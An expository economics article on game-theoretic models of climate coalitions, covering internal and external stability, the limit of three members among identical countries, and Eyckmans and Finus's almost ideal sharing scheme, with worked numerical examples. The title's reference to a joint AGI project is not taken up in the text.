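# Transfer schemes and the size of stable coalitions: results from climate simulations and what they imply for a joint AGI project

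## How economists model whether countries join a climate agreement

In an international climate agreement, states commit to limiting their greenhouse gas emissions. Economists call cutting emissions abatement and treat it as a public good, because every country benefits from a cut but only the country that makes it pays. So each country has a reason to leave the cutting to others, and no world government can overrule it. According to a chapter on environmental treaties by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, the International Court of Justice can neither make a treaty-breaking state defend itself nor force a penalty on it. A climate agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that every member does at least as well inside it as outside. Since the early 1990s, economists have used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to study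 how many countries such an agreement can keep as members.

### A game in two stages

Most of this work starts from a simple two-stage model, which Finus (2008) describes in a survey of the field, *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*. In the first stage, all countries decide simultaneously, and only once, whether to sign a single agreement that is open to any country. The signatories form a coalition, called the grand coalition if it includes every country. In the second stage, all countries choose how much to abate. A country's payoff is its benefit from total global abatement minus the cost of its own abatement. Members choose the abatement levels that maximise the sum of their payoffs, while each outsider maximises only its own payoff. The basic version has no payments between countries. Other versions add transfers, which are payments between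 members that redistribute the coalition's gains without changing their total.

To solve the game, economists work backwards. They compute what every country would get in the second stage under each possible coalition, then look for coalitions in which nobody regrets its decision about signing. Such a coalition has to pass two tests. It is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. Write π_i(S) for what country i gets when the coalition is S. Internal stability then requires, for every member i,

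π_i(S) ≥ π_i(S without i)

The right-hand side is the member's free-rider payoff, which is what it would get if it alone left and the rest kept cooperating. A coalition is externally stable if no outsider would get more by joining alone than it gets now. D'Aspremont and colleagues devised the two tests in 1983 to study business cartels. Carraro and Siniscalco's *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (1993) and Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) were among the first papers to apply them to environmental treaties.

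The free-rider payoff depends heavily on what the model assumes the remaining members will do when a country leaves. In this model, they keep the treaty and do not try to punish the leaver, but they abate somewhat less because they no longer count the leaver's benefit in the sum they are maximising. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) describes each country's choice as a trade-off. A member contributes more than it would as a free rider, but a free rider loses its influence on the others, who stop taking its climate damage into account.

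A rival approach, which Chander and Tulkens developed in the 1990s, assumes that if any country leaves, all the others go back to acting alone. Under that threat, and with suitable transfers, even the grand coalition of all countries is stable. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (2019) objects that the threat is not credible, because once a country has left, at least some of the others would do better to go on cooperating than to carry it out. Finus adds that a theory in which full cooperation is the only stable outcome can do little to explain why global cooperation is so hard to achieve. Most research on coalition size has therefore kept the milder assumption about how the others respond, and much of its pessimism comes from that assumption.

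Two simplifications also limit what the model can show. Finus distinguishes the temptation not to sign from the temptation to sign and then cheat. The two-stage game covers only the first, because it assumes that every country that signs complies. It also treats each country as a single decision maker, with no elections or lobbies, that knows its costs and benefits exactly.

### Why the coalition stops at three

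The best-known result needs only a little algebra. Suppose that there are N identical countries, that country i abates q_i, and that total abatement is Q. Each country's payoff is

b·Q − c·q_i²/2

where b is the benefit that every country draws from one unit of abatement anywhere, and c sets how steeply the cost rises. An outsider abates until one more unit would cost it as much as it gains, that is until c·q = b, so it abates b/c. A coalition of s countries counts the benefit to all s of them. Its members go on until c·q = s·b, and each abates s·b/c. Adding up over members and outsiders gives

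Q = (b/c)·(s² − s + N)

Putting these quantities back into the payoff shows what each country gets when the coalition has s members:

- member: (b²/c)·(N − s + s²/2)
- outsider: (b²/c)·(N − s + s² − 1/2)

A member that leaves becomes an outsider facing a coalition of s − 1, so its free-rider payoff is (b²/c)·(N + s² − 3s + 3/2). Staying is at least as good as leaving when

s² − 4s + 3 ≤ 0, or (s − 1)(s − 3) ≤ 0

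and for a real coalition of two or more countries that means two or three. The test for outsiders comes out as s(s − 2) ≥ 0, which every coalition of two or more passes. With two members in place, a third country is exactly indifferent between joining and staying out; if it joins when indifferent, the coalition has three members. A fourth never comes in. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008), in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, reach the same inequality from a model written in terms of emissions and damages. Notice that b, c and N have all dropped out of it. The limit is three whether abatement is cheap or dear, and whether the world has ten countries or two hundred.

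Large coalitions are unstable because the saving from leaving grows with the square of the coalition's size, s, while the losses grow only linearly. A country that leaves cuts its abatement from s·b/c to b/c, which saves it (b²/2c)·(s² − 1) in abatement costs. It loses (b²/c)·(s − 1) in benefits from its own reduced abatement, and the same amount again because each of the other s − 1 members abates b/c less. The saving equals the losses in a coalition of three and exceeds them in any larger one. The leaver's only penalty is that each remaining member abates b/c less, however large the coalition was.

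The FAO chapter works through the model for ten countries, with b = 10 and c = 0.25. The table below shows the payoffs in arbitrary units.

| Members | Payoff of each member | Free-rider payoff of a member | Sum over all ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 3,800 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 4,600 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 6,200 | 74,000 |
| 7 | 11,000 | 15,800 | 138,800 |
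| 10 | 20,000 | 32,600 | 200,000 |

With no agreement, each country gets 3,800, and in the grand coalition each would get more than five times as much. Yet a country that leaves the grand coalition saves 19,800 in costs and loses only 7,200 in benefits. The chapter acknowledges that the model does not explain which three countries sign in the three-country outcome, since each would rather be one of the seven outside, which get 6,200 each.

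### Large coalitions that gain little

The limit of three countries depends on benefits that rise linearly with total abatement and costs that rise with the square of a country's own abatement. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* puts the limit at two when damages grow faster than emissions. Barrett tried several benefit and cost functions. In one, where each further unit of total abatement is worth less than the one before, the stable coalition can have any size up to the grand coalition, depending on the parameter values. But when there are many countries, a large share of them signs only if full cooperation would barely improve on no cooperation. Carraro and Siniscalco (1991), in *Strategies for the International Protection*, the discussion paper that preceded their article, had likewise found large stable coalitions where countries' environments depend little on one another.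 Stable agreements achieve little when cooperation would matter most, a pattern Finus and McGinty (2015) call the paradox of cooperation.

The grand coalition can be stable if marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of abatement, rises ever more slowly as a country abates more. But *Stable International Environmental Agreements* shows that, under this assumption, large coalitions short of full membership abate very little. A country joins only if the existing members respond by multiplying their own abatement, and they can do that repeatedly only if they started from almost nothing. In one case with a hundred countries, 23 form a stable coalition, and the entry of the last one raises each member's abatement about 130-fold. Even then, each member abates a fraction of its optimal amount that has 65 zeros after the decimal point. Coalitions are also larger in models where the coalition sets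 its abatement first and outsiders react. But the coalition then has a reason to abate less, because outsiders respond by abating more, and the extra abatement is again small.

Modeling negotiations over time is a more promising way to get larger coalitions. Harstad accepts that a stable coalition has at most three members in the static game, then adds investment in green technology and lets the coalition choose how long its treaty lasts. A small coalition may prefer a short treaty, in the hope that more countries will sign the next one. But short treaties discourage investment, because a country that has already invested can expect a tighter emission cap at the next negotiation. The lower investment hurts every country, including the one that stayed out, so free-riding is less attractive and the coalition can be larger.

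### From algebra to numerical models

Once a model lets countries differ in both costs and benefits, as real ones do, the algebra soon becomes unmanageable. Economists then use integrated assessment models, which are numerical models that link the economy, emissions and climate damage, here by world region. They run the model once for each coalition they want to test, with the members maximising their joint welfare over a century or more and every other region maximising its own. Then they run it again with one member outside. The difference between that region's two payoffs is its incentive to stay. Testing every coalition can take many runs, since a model with twelve regions, such as STACO (short for Stability of Coalitions), has 4,083 possible coalitions of two or more.

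Lessmann, Kornek and colleagues (2014) compared five of these models in *The stability and effectiveness of climate coalitions*. They name three things the models can do that the simple algebra cannot: represent measured differences between regions, estimate the size of effects that work in opposite directions, and include the reaction of outsiders, who may burn more fossil fuel when a coalition burns less (carbon leakage). But the models' inputs are uncertain. Without cooperation, climate damage in 2100 is 1.6 per cent of economic output in the RICE model and 9.3 per cent in WITCH, and the region that suffers most from an extra tonne of emissions is different in each of the five models. Finus, who works with the STACO model himself, advises drawing only qualitative conclusions from such models, and those "with a grain of salt". A pattern that appears in several models is more trustworthy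 than any one model's list of coalition members.

Comparing results across models requires a common scale, since their units and their stakes differ. Lessmann and colleagues use the closing-the-gap index. For welfare, it is

(world welfare with the coalition − world welfare with none) ÷ (world welfare with the grand coalition − world welfare with none)

so that 0 stands for no cooperation and 1 for full cooperation. The same formula with emission cuts in place of welfare gives an index for abatement. In the FAO example the three-country coalition raises world welfare from 38,000 to 57,200 out of a possible 200,000, which is an index of 0.12; for abatement it is 0.07. The algebra also shows how much the number of countries matters. In a world of only three, the stable coalition is the grand coalition and the index is 1. With a hundred countries, three members close about a thousandth of the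 gap.

The index also reflects how much members contribute, unlike a head count. Two large regions with cheap abatement may close more of the gap than five small ones.

### What transfers might change

Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge point out that transfers don't help identical countries form a stable coalition, because all members of an unstable coalition have the same incentive to leave and none has anything to spare for the others. In the FAO example, the grand coalition of ten countries has 200,000 to divide, but its members would need 326,000 in total for each to be as well off as it would be if it alone left. No division of the 200,000 would therefore give every member enough to stay.

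The result can change when countries differ. A coalition that abates where abatement is cheapest may put most of the work on a country that benefits little from it, while another member gains a great deal and does almost nothing. In the STACO model, China is roughly in the first position and the European Union in the second. China would leave such a coalition if it got no payment, but the Union might be able to pay it enough to stay and still be better off. Carraro and Siniscalco found in 1993 that transfers financed by the members themselves can bring in more signatories, though in their model this worked only if some countries first committed to cooperating. Economists have since designed sharing rules, most notably the almost ideal sharing scheme, based on what each member would get by free-riding. These rules are meant to remove the reason for leaving whenever the coalition's gains are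 large enough.

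## The almost ideal sharing scheme: definition, proofs and a worked example

A country will stay in a coalition only if it receives at least its free-rider payoff. The sharing rule in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities* (Eyckmans and Finus, 2004) therefore gives every member its free-rider payoff first, then divides whatever is left. A longer version under the same title (Eyckmans and Finus, 2009) adds a worked example and a comparison with older rules.

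### The rule

The worth of a coalition is the sum of its members' payoffs before any division among them. Write W(S) for the worth of coalition S and, as before, π_i(S without i) for the free-rider payoff of member i. The coalition surplus is what remains of the worth once every member has received its free-rider payoff:

σ(S) = W(S) − the sum of π_i(S without i) over all members i

Under the almost ideal sharing scheme, member i ends up with

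π_i(S without i) + λ_i·σ(S)

where the weights λ_i are zero or more and add up to one. Outsiders keep what they get on their own and take no part in the transfers. The name covers a whole class of rules, one for each choice of weights. Equal weights split the surplus evenly, and other weights can express some idea of fairness.

The formula sets what each member should end up with, and the member's transfer is that amount minus what it earns inside the coalition before transfers. A country that earns 3 and is due 5 receives 2 from the others, while one that earns 9 and is due 7 pays 2.

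Eyckmans and Finus compare the rule to a bargain in which each party's free-rider payoff is its threat point (what it gets if it leaves) and its weight is its bargaining power. Threat points are fixed in an ordinary bargain, but here they depend on who is in the coalition. When outsiders benefit from what the coalition does, each new member raises the amount that every existing member could get by leaving.

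Applying the rule requires knowing what a country would get outside each possible coalition. Eyckmans and Finus use a partition function, which lists the worth of each coalition and the payoff of every outsider. Much of the older theory of cooperation left out outsiders' payoffs. It assigned each coalition a worth that did not depend on the outsiders, and mostly asked how to divide the worth of the grand coalition.

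### Why it is only "almost" ideal

A coalition is potentially internally stable if its surplus is zero or more. The scheme then gives every member at least its free-rider payoff, so none gains by leaving. Conversely, if a coalition is internally stable under any division, each member must be getting at least its free-rider payoff, and summing over the members shows that the surplus cannot be negative. So the scheme makes internally stable every coalition that some set of transfers could make internally stable.

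The scheme cannot stabilize a coalition whose surplus is negative, because the formula then divides a shortage and every member with a positive weight gets less than it would by leaving. This is why Eyckmans and Finus call the scheme "almost" ideal. In the FAO chapter's example of ten identical countries, a coalition of four already has a negative surplus, so the scheme doesn't help.

### A four-player example

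Eyckmans and Finus illustrate the scheme with four non-identical players, a, b, c and d, who each get nothing if no coalition forms. The table lists every possible coalition. The claims are the sum of the members' free-rider payoffs, and the last column adds the outsiders' payoffs to the coalition's worth.

| Coalition | Worth | Claims | Surplus | Total for all four players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
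| a, b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| a, c | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 2/3 |
| a, d | 2 1/3 | 0 | 2 1/3 | 5 1/3 |
| b, c | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 1/3 |
| b, d | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 1/3 |
| c, d | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| a, b, c | 9 | 6 2/3 | 2 1/3 | 13 1/3 |
| a, b, d | 5 1/3 | 5 1/3 | 0 | 8 1/3 |
| a, c, d | 5 1/3 | 6 1/3 | −1 | 12 1/3 |
| b, c, d | 8 | 9 | −1 | 12 1/3 |
| a, b, c, d | 17 2/3 | 18 2/3 | −1 | 17 2/3 |

The coalition {a,b,c} is worth 9. If a leaves, b and c stay together and a gets 3 1/3 as an outsider. If only b leaves, it gets 2 1/3, and if only c leaves, it gets 1. These outsider payoffs add up to 6 2/3, which leaves a surplus of 2 1/3. Splitting the surplus equally gives each member another 7/9, so a gets 4 1/9, b gets 3 1/9 and c gets 1 7/9, and no member does better by leaving.

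The grand coalition is not stable, although it produces far more. When d joins {a,b,c}, the worth rises from 9 to 17 2/3. Since d was getting 4 1/3 outside, the four players are jointly 4 1/3 better off. But their claims, which are what each could get by leaving, rise by more than that. With d in the coalition, a could get 4 1/3 by leaving instead of 3 1/3, b could get 7 instead of 2 1/3, and c could get 3 instead of 1. Together with the 4 1/3 that d would get by leaving, the claims come to 18 2/3, one more than there is to share. With equal weights, each player would get a quarter of a unit less inside the grand coalition than it would by leaving.

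So the best coalition that transfers can hold together is {a,b,c}. It brings the four players 13 1/3 in total, or 75.5 per cent of what the grand coalition would bring. Because the players get nothing without a coalition, the closing-the-gap index is also 0.755.

### What the scheme guarantees

The proofs all use one property of the rule. An outsider j that joins coalition S gets its free-rider payoff, which is what it was already getting outside S, plus a share of the enlarged coalition's surplus. It therefore gains by joining only if that surplus is positive, in which case the enlarged coalition is potentially internally stable and no member wants to leave once j has joined.

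A stable coalition therefore always exists. The process starts with every country acting alone. If no country wants to join another, this outcome is stable. Otherwise some pair has a positive surplus, and neither member wants to leave under the scheme. If a third country wants to join them, the coalition of three is internally stable for the same reason. Each step adds a member, so the process must stop, at the latest at the grand coalition, which has no outsiders.

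With this proof alone, the stable outcome could still be no cooperation. To rule that out, Eyckmans and Finus assume superadditivity, which means that when a country joins, the joint payoff of the coalition and the newcomer does not fall. Every pair then has a surplus of zero or more, and the process can start from a coalition of two.

In the example, the outcome depends on which pair forms first. If a and b form a pair, c joins them and d stays out. If a and d form a pair first, b gains nothing by joining, because {a,b,d} has a surplus of zero, and c stays out because {a,c,d} has a negative surplus. The pair {a,d} is then stable, although it brings the four players only 5 1/3 in total. Five coalitions are stable under the scheme: {a,b,c}, {a,b,d} and the three pairs that include d. They achieve between 30 and 75 per cent of the maximum, and the model does not predict which will form.

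The choice of weights does not affect which coalitions are stable. Internal stability depends only on whether the surplus is negative, which the weights do not change. An outsider joins if it would get any share of a positive surplus, however small. In the model, countries can therefore argue about how to split the surplus without putting the agreement at risk. By contrast, earlier studies of dissimilar countries had found that different sharing rules led to different stable coalitions.

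The proof requires every weight to be above zero, but the definition allows weights of zero. If a's weight in {a,b,c} is zero, a gets 3 1/3 whether or not it joins b and c, so it has no reason to join. The pair {b,c}, which is unstable under equal weights, then becomes stable, and the total for all four players is 7 1/3 instead of 13 1/3. A newcomer must therefore be offered at least slightly more than its free-rider payoff.

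### The best coalition that transfers can hold

The most important result for climate policy concerns games with positive externalities. Eyckmans and Finus define these as games in which, whenever a country joins the coalition, no remaining outsider loses and at least one gains, if any are left. They claim that in every such game, the scheme stabilizes whichever potentially internally stable coalition has the highest total payoff for members and outsiders together.

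The proof is by contradiction. That coalition, S*, is internally stable, so it could be unstable only if an outsider wanted to join. The enlarged coalition would then have a positive surplus and be potentially internally stable. The members of S* and the newcomer would jointly be better off, and the remaining outsiders would gain too, so the total payoff would be higher than with S*. This contradicts the choice of S* as the best coalition.

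One step in this argument does not follow from positive externalities alone. A positive surplus means that the enlarged coalition's worth exceeds its members' free-rider payoffs, but it may still be less than what the same countries were getting before the newcomer joined. Suppose three countries, X, Y and Z, each get nothing alone. X and Y together are worth 10, any other pair is worth 2, and whoever stays out of a pair gets 1. All three together are worth 5. Outsiders gain when a pair forms, so externalities are positive. The best coalition is X and Y, which gives the three countries a total of 11. But free-rider payoffs in the grand coalition add up to only 3, which leaves a surplus of 2, and Z joins to get a share of it. The grand coalition is therefore the only stable one, and it gives the three countries a total of 5.

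Superadditivity closes the gap, because it requires that S* and the newcomer are no worse off in total when they merge. The 2004 version of the proposition assumed superadditivity. The 2009 version dropped the assumption and presented the result as more general, but the example of X, Y and Z shows that the result needs superadditivity or a similar condition. The four-player example is superadditive, so its figure of 75.5 per cent is still valid.

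Superadditivity can fail in climate models because the members of a growing coalition can lose more from carbon leakage than they gain from working together. Eyckmans and Finus report that superadditivity holds in a climate model with six world regions, but that models of this type guarantee it only if the coalition sets its emissions before the outsiders do. Modellers therefore have to check whether the scheme stabilises the best available coalition in a given model.

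### When outsiders lose

In some agreements, outsiders lose when the coalition grows, which economists call a negative externality. A customs union, for example, abolishes tariffs among its members and charges a common tariff on imports from everyone else. Weikard (2005), in *Cartel Stability under an Optimal Sharing Rule*, found that in such cases the grand coalition is the only stable one, provided that members share the gains well. Eyckmans and Finus reach the same result for their scheme, provided that superadditivity holds.

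This follows from building a coalition one member at a time. Under superadditivity, each newcomer raises the coalition's worth by at least what it was getting outside. The finished coalition is therefore worth at least the sum of what its members were getting just before they joined. A member that leaves the finished coalition faces a group at least as large as the one it faced before joining, and since larger groups hurt outsiders more, it gets no more than it did then. The coalition's worth is therefore enough to give every member what it would get by leaving, so every coalition is potentially internally stable. Ties aside, an outsider can always gain by joining, so the coalition can grow until it includes everyone.

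A stable grand coalition can leave all its members worse off than if no coalition had formed. Suppose that three countries get 10 each if no coalition forms. If two of them form a coalition, the pair gets 21 and the third country gets 2. All three together get 24. This game is superadditive. In the grand coalition, each country claims only the 2 it would get by leaving, so the surplus is 18. With equal weights, each country gets 8, so none of them leaves, even though each would get 10 if there were no coalition.

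In a potentially internally stable coalition, the scheme gives each member at least its free-rider payoff. With positive externalities, that payoff is at least what the member would get if every country acted alone, because a free-rider benefits from the remaining members' cooperation.

Eyckmans, Finus and Mallozzi (2012), in *A New Class of Welfare Maximizing Stable Sharing Rules for Partition Function Games with Externalities*, restrict the case of negative externalities to games in which the grand coalition yields the highest total payoff, a property they call cohesiveness. In such games the three countries cannot all lose, but one still can. If all three together are worth 31 instead of 24, the surplus is 25, and weights of one fifth, two fifths and two fifths give the countries 7, 12 and 12. The first country had 10 before any coalition formed, so it has lost 3, but it stays because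 leaving would be worse. The weights do not affect stability, but here they can determine whether a member is better or worse off than with no agreement.

### Why older sharing rules fail

Before the scheme, economists who studied coalitions of unlike countries mostly borrowed sharing rules from the older theory. Eyckmans and Finus test three of them on the four-player example:

- The Shapley value gives each member the average of what it adds to the worth, taken over all the orders in which the members could have joined.
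- The nucleolus compares what each smaller group of members receives with what that group would be worth as a coalition of its own, and makes the smallest margin as large as possible.
- The Nash bargaining solution gives each member what it would get if no coalition existed, plus a weighted share of the coalition's gain over that.

None of these rules takes account of the free-rider payoffs. The table shows the result for {a,b,c}, whose worth is 9. The weights in the last row are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3.

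| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-rider payoff | 3 1/3 | 2 1/3 | 1 |
| Almost ideal sharing scheme, equal weights | 4 1/9 | 3 1/9 | 1 7/9 |
| Shapley value | 2 1/3 | 3 1/3 | 3 1/3 |
| Nash bargaining, equal weights | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nash bargaining, unequal weights | 1 1/2 | 3 | 4 1/2 |

Under every older rule in the table, and also under the nucleolus, a gets less than 3 1/3 and leaves. With equal Nash weights, a is only a third of a unit short, while b and c together have 2 2/3 more than they need to stay. The coalition breaks up even though b and c could easily make up a's shortfall.

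The older rules also fail to stabilise {a,b,d}, whose worth exactly covers its claims, so none stabilises a coalition of three. Under the Shapley value and the equal-weight Nash rule, no outcome is stable. With equal Nash weights, for example, a would join c and d to raise its payoff from 1 to 1 7/9, but d would then leave to get 3 1/3 outside. The best stable result under any of the older rules is the pair {c,d}, under the unequal Nash weights. Its total of 8 is 45.3 per cent of the maximum, against 75.5 per cent for the scheme. Both percentages come from illustrative payoffs, so the size of the difference is not evidence about real agreements.

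The scheme gives up rewarding members for what they contribute, and instead bases their shares on what they could get by staying out. In {a,b,c}, a adds the least on average and so gets the smallest share under the Shapley value, but the scheme gives it the largest share because it would do best as a free rider.

Many people would find the Shapley value fairer. Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2004), in *Sharing the surplus*, set out its principles: players with equal influence are treated equally, a player who makes no difference to anyone gets nothing, and the division does not depend on whether the players settle two issues together or separately. They extend the Shapley value to cases with externalities by averaging a coalition's worth over the ways outsiders might group themselves, and they apply it to six world regions in a climate model. They assume that all the players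 end up in one coalition, so their rule sets out how countries should divide the gains once everyone has agreed to take part. Eyckmans and Finus instead ask which divisions would make countries take part.

### Related rules and the later version

Several economists arrived at similar rules at about the same time. Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus used the scheme in a 2006 article, *Optimal Transfers and Participation Decisions in International Environmental Agreements*, to study the climate model with six regions. Eyckmans and Finus report that the largest stable coalitions in that model had four members. Weikard (2009), in the published version of his paper, calls a sharing rule optimal if it stabilises every coalition that could be stable under any rule.

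The rule usually credited to Weikard divides the whole worth in proportion to the members' free-rider payoffs. Member i gets

W(S) × π_i(S without i) ÷ the sum of all members' free-rider payoffs

This is the almost ideal sharing scheme with weights proportional to the free-rider payoffs. The worth of {a,b,c} is 1.35 times the sum of its members' free-rider payoffs, so each member gets 1.35 times its own: 4.50 for a, 3.15 for b and 1.35 for c. Compared with equal weights, proportional weights give more to a and b and less to c, which has the smallest free-rider payoff.

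The proportional rule works only if free-rider payoffs are positive. In the example's two-player coalitions, all the claims are zero, so the formula would divide by zero. The rule's result also depends on the zero point from which payoffs are measured. If 10 were added to every player's payoff in every situation, the players' incentives would not change, but the proportions would be closer to equal. With equal weights, the division of the gains would stay the same.

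In their 2012 paper, Eyckmans and colleagues rename the scheme the Proportional Surplus Sharing Scheme, a confusing choice, since it still allows any weights. They keep the main results, including the claim that positive externalities are enough for the best available coalition to be stable, with the same faulty step in the proof. Their main addition is an argument for equal weights, based on three axioms:

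- Coalitional efficiency: members divide the whole worth among themselves, and outsiders keep their own payoffs.
- Additivity: if two games are combined into one, each player gets the sum of what it would get in the two games separately.
- Anonymity: a player's payoff does not depend on its name.

The paper shows that equal division of the surplus, which gives each member equal weight, satisfies all three axioms, but its claim that no other rule does cannot be right as stated. Dividing the whole worth equally, which would give a, b and c 3 each, also satisfies them, because nothing is left over, the shares from two games add up, and names play no role. The Shapley value does too. Singling out equal division of the surplus would require a further axiom that refers to the free-rider payoffs. The proportional rule violates additivity because its weights change with the payoffs, but the case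 for equal weights over other weights remains a matter of judgement.

### What the scheme assumes

The results hold for a world with at most one coalition. If several could coexist, a country that left one might join another or found a new one, and its free-rider payoff would depend on how the other coalitions responded. Eyckmans and colleagues leave this case to future research, because the threat points would then depend on one another.

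The scheme also protects only against countries that leave one at a time. This limitation matters less when externalities are positive, because two countries that leave together and then act separately leave a smaller coalition behind, so each does no better than if it had left alone. But the scheme does not guarantee stability against groups that leave and keep cooperating among themselves. In the example, {a,b,c} is stable against such groups too. The most tempting exit is for b and c, who would be worth 3 as a pair but get a total of 4 8/9 inside the coalition.

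Finally, the rule requires everyone to know every country's free-rider payoff. This payoff is hypothetical, so it has to be estimated, and each member has a reason to exaggerate its own. Suppose that c in {a,b,c} would get 1 by leaving but could convince the others that it would get 2. The apparent surplus would fall from 2 1/3 to 1 1/3, and c would get 2 4/9 instead of 1 7/9. By exaggerating by one unit, c would gain two thirds of a unit, which a and b would lose. If all three exaggerated by one unit, their claims would total 9 2/3, which is more than the coalition is worth, and it would look as if transfers could not hold the coalition together when in fact they could.

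## Why differences between countries can enlarge a stable coalition

The almost ideal sharing scheme can stabilise a coalition only if the coalition's surplus is zero or more, and among identical countries no coalition of more than three meets this condition. Real countries differ in how much they gain from abatement and how much it costs them. Theorists have found that differences in gains can give much larger coalitions a surplus. Differences in costs alone cannot, which is surprising because cheap abatement in some countries seems like an opportunity an agreement should exploit.

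### One large gainer and four small ones

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Five countries have the payoff function of the identical-country case with c = 1, except that each country i has its own benefit b_i from a unit of abatement anywhere:

b_i·Q − q_i²/2

One country gains 7 from each unit of abatement, and the other four gain 1 each. "Large" and "small" refer to these benefits, not to population or territory. Acting alone, each country abates until one more unit costs as much as the country gains from it, so the large country abates 7 units and each small one abates 1. In the grand coalition, all five count the combined benefit of 11, so each abates 11 units, for a total of 55.

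| | Large country | Each small country | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 52.5 | 10.5 | 94.5 |
| Grand coalition before transfers | 324.5 | −5.5 | 302.5 |
| Free-rider payoff | 136.5 | 40.5 | 298.5 |
| Grand coalition, surplus shared equally | 137.3 | 41.3 | 302.5 |

Without transfers, a small country in the grand coalition pays 60.5 for abatement that brings it 55, so it loses 5.5. It could get 40.5 by leaving, so it needs a payment of at least 46 to stay. The four small countries together need 184. The large country can pay up to 188 before it would rather leave. That leaves a surplus of 4, so transfers can hold all five countries together. If all five had a benefit of 1, the surplus would be −20 and transfers could not hold them together.

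The grand coalition is stable only by a small margin. If the large country gains 6 per unit instead of 7, the coalition is worth 250 but its members could get 260 by leaving, so the surplus is −10 and no transfers can make it stable. The break-even benefit is about 6.74. At a benefit of 6, transfers can still stabilize a coalition of the large country and three small ones, which closes three quarters of the gap in world welfare.

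### Why unequal benefits help and unequal costs do not

To see the role of costs, let each country also have its own cost parameter c_i, so that abating q_i costs it c_i·q_i²/2. Each member i then affects the surplus in two ways. If another member j leaves, i stops counting j's benefit and abates b_j/c_i less, which costs the leaver b_j²/c_i. If i itself leaves, it stops working for the others and saves, net of what it loses from its own lower abatement, the square of the other members' combined benefit divided by 2c_i. Adding up the penalties and subtracting the savings gives

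surplus = the sum over all members i of (1/c_i) × [sum of the others' squared benefits − half the square of the others' summed benefits]

Finus and McGinty (2015), in *The Anti-Paradox of Cooperation*, derive an equivalent formula in which the cost parameter appears only outside the brackets. A country with cheap abatement saves more by leaving, but it also harms other countries more, by the same factor, when they leave.

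If all s members have the same benefit b, every bracket equals b²·(s − 1)(3 − s)/2. This is negative when the coalition has more than three members, so the weighted sum of the brackets is also negative for any positive weights 1/c_i. Cost differences alone therefore leave the limit at three members.

One very large benefit changes the result because its square appears in both terms but is halved in the second. In the example, the bracket for each small country is 52 − 50 = 2 and the bracket for the large country is 4 − 8 = −4, which gives the surplus of 4. As the large benefit rises further, the surplus eventually becomes positive for any number of members. Weikard proved a similar result for countries that may all differ from one another. According to Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, he showed that transfers can stabilise the grand coalition if one country's marginal benefit is high enough.

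Finus and McGinty explain the contrast by starting with what countries do before they sign an agreement, when each abates until its marginal cost equals its own marginal benefit. If benefits are equal, marginal costs are already equal, however much the cost curves differ, so moving abatement between countries would save nothing. If benefits differ, the country that gains most pays 7 for its last unit of abatement, while those that gain little stop at 1. Moving abatement to where it is cheaper then saves money, and only members of an agreement share that saving, which gives them a reason to stay.

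Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge find the same contrast with two types of country, in a model where the benefit of abatement is avoided damage. When only abatement costs differ, a high-cost country can pay a low-cost one to join it, but adding a third member reduces the coalition's surplus to exactly zero. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge put the limit at two countries because they require every member to be strictly better off inside. Finus and McGinty put it at three only because they let a country join when it is equally well off inside and outside.

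Once benefits differ, costs do affect the size of the surplus. In the example, the surplus would rise from 4 to 12 if abatement in the four small countries became half as expensive, and fall to zero if it became twice as expensive. But with a large benefit of 6, every bracket is negative, so no change in costs could make the grand coalition stable.

Cost differences can also raise the total gains from cooperation. In a three-country example, Finus and McGinty make costs very unequal while keeping the sum of the cost parameters fixed, and the gain from full cooperation rises about seventeenfold. Much of this increase comes from how they built the comparison, since two of the three countries can now abate at a twenty-fifth of the original cost. When they make only the benefits unequal, to the same degree, the gain rises by 37 per cent.

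Without transfers, differences between countries usually make coalitions smaller, because members that do more than their share of the work are not compensated. Finus and McGinty found an exception when the countries with the highest benefits also have the lowest costs. Each country's work then roughly matches its gain, and even a grand coalition can be stable without payments. In their example with ten countries, two of them receive 84 per cent of the benefits and can abate at less than a thousandth of the others' cost. Climate change is probably closer to the opposite case, as they acknowledge, because industrialised countries tend to care more about emission cuts and to face steeper costs. In that case, stable coalitions without transfers have fewer than three members.

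Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge also claimed that, without transfers, one high-damage and one low-damage country could form a stable pair if their damages differed by no more than 40 per cent. Glanemann (2012) showed in a published comment that this is wrong because, although neither member of such a pair wants to leave, any other high-damage country would gain by joining.

### Who pays, and when the money runs out

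The title of Barrett's 2001 paper, *International Cooperation for Sale*, fits the five-country example, in which the large country pays the small ones to participate. The table shows what happens as the large country, with a benefit of 7, recruits more small ones. The last row adds a fifth small country to the example.

| Small members | Payment each needs | Total needed | Most the large country can pay | Surplus |
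|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5 | 23.5 | 48.5 | 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 96 | 36 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 112.5 | 142.5 | 30 |
| 4 | 46 | 184 | 188 | 4 |
| 5 | 55.5 | 277.5 | 232.5 | −45 |

The money runs out because each recruit raises the payments needed to keep the others, as d did in the four-player example. The fifth small country would itself need 55.5 and would raise the payment to each of the other four by 9.5. Total payments would rise by 93.5, but the large country could afford only 44.5 more.

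The small countries together get more of the benefit than the large country that pays them. If the five countries share the surplus equally, the large country pays out 187.2 and ends up 84.8 better off than with no cooperation, while the small countries together gain 123.2. The large country is only 0.8 better off than it would be as a free rider.

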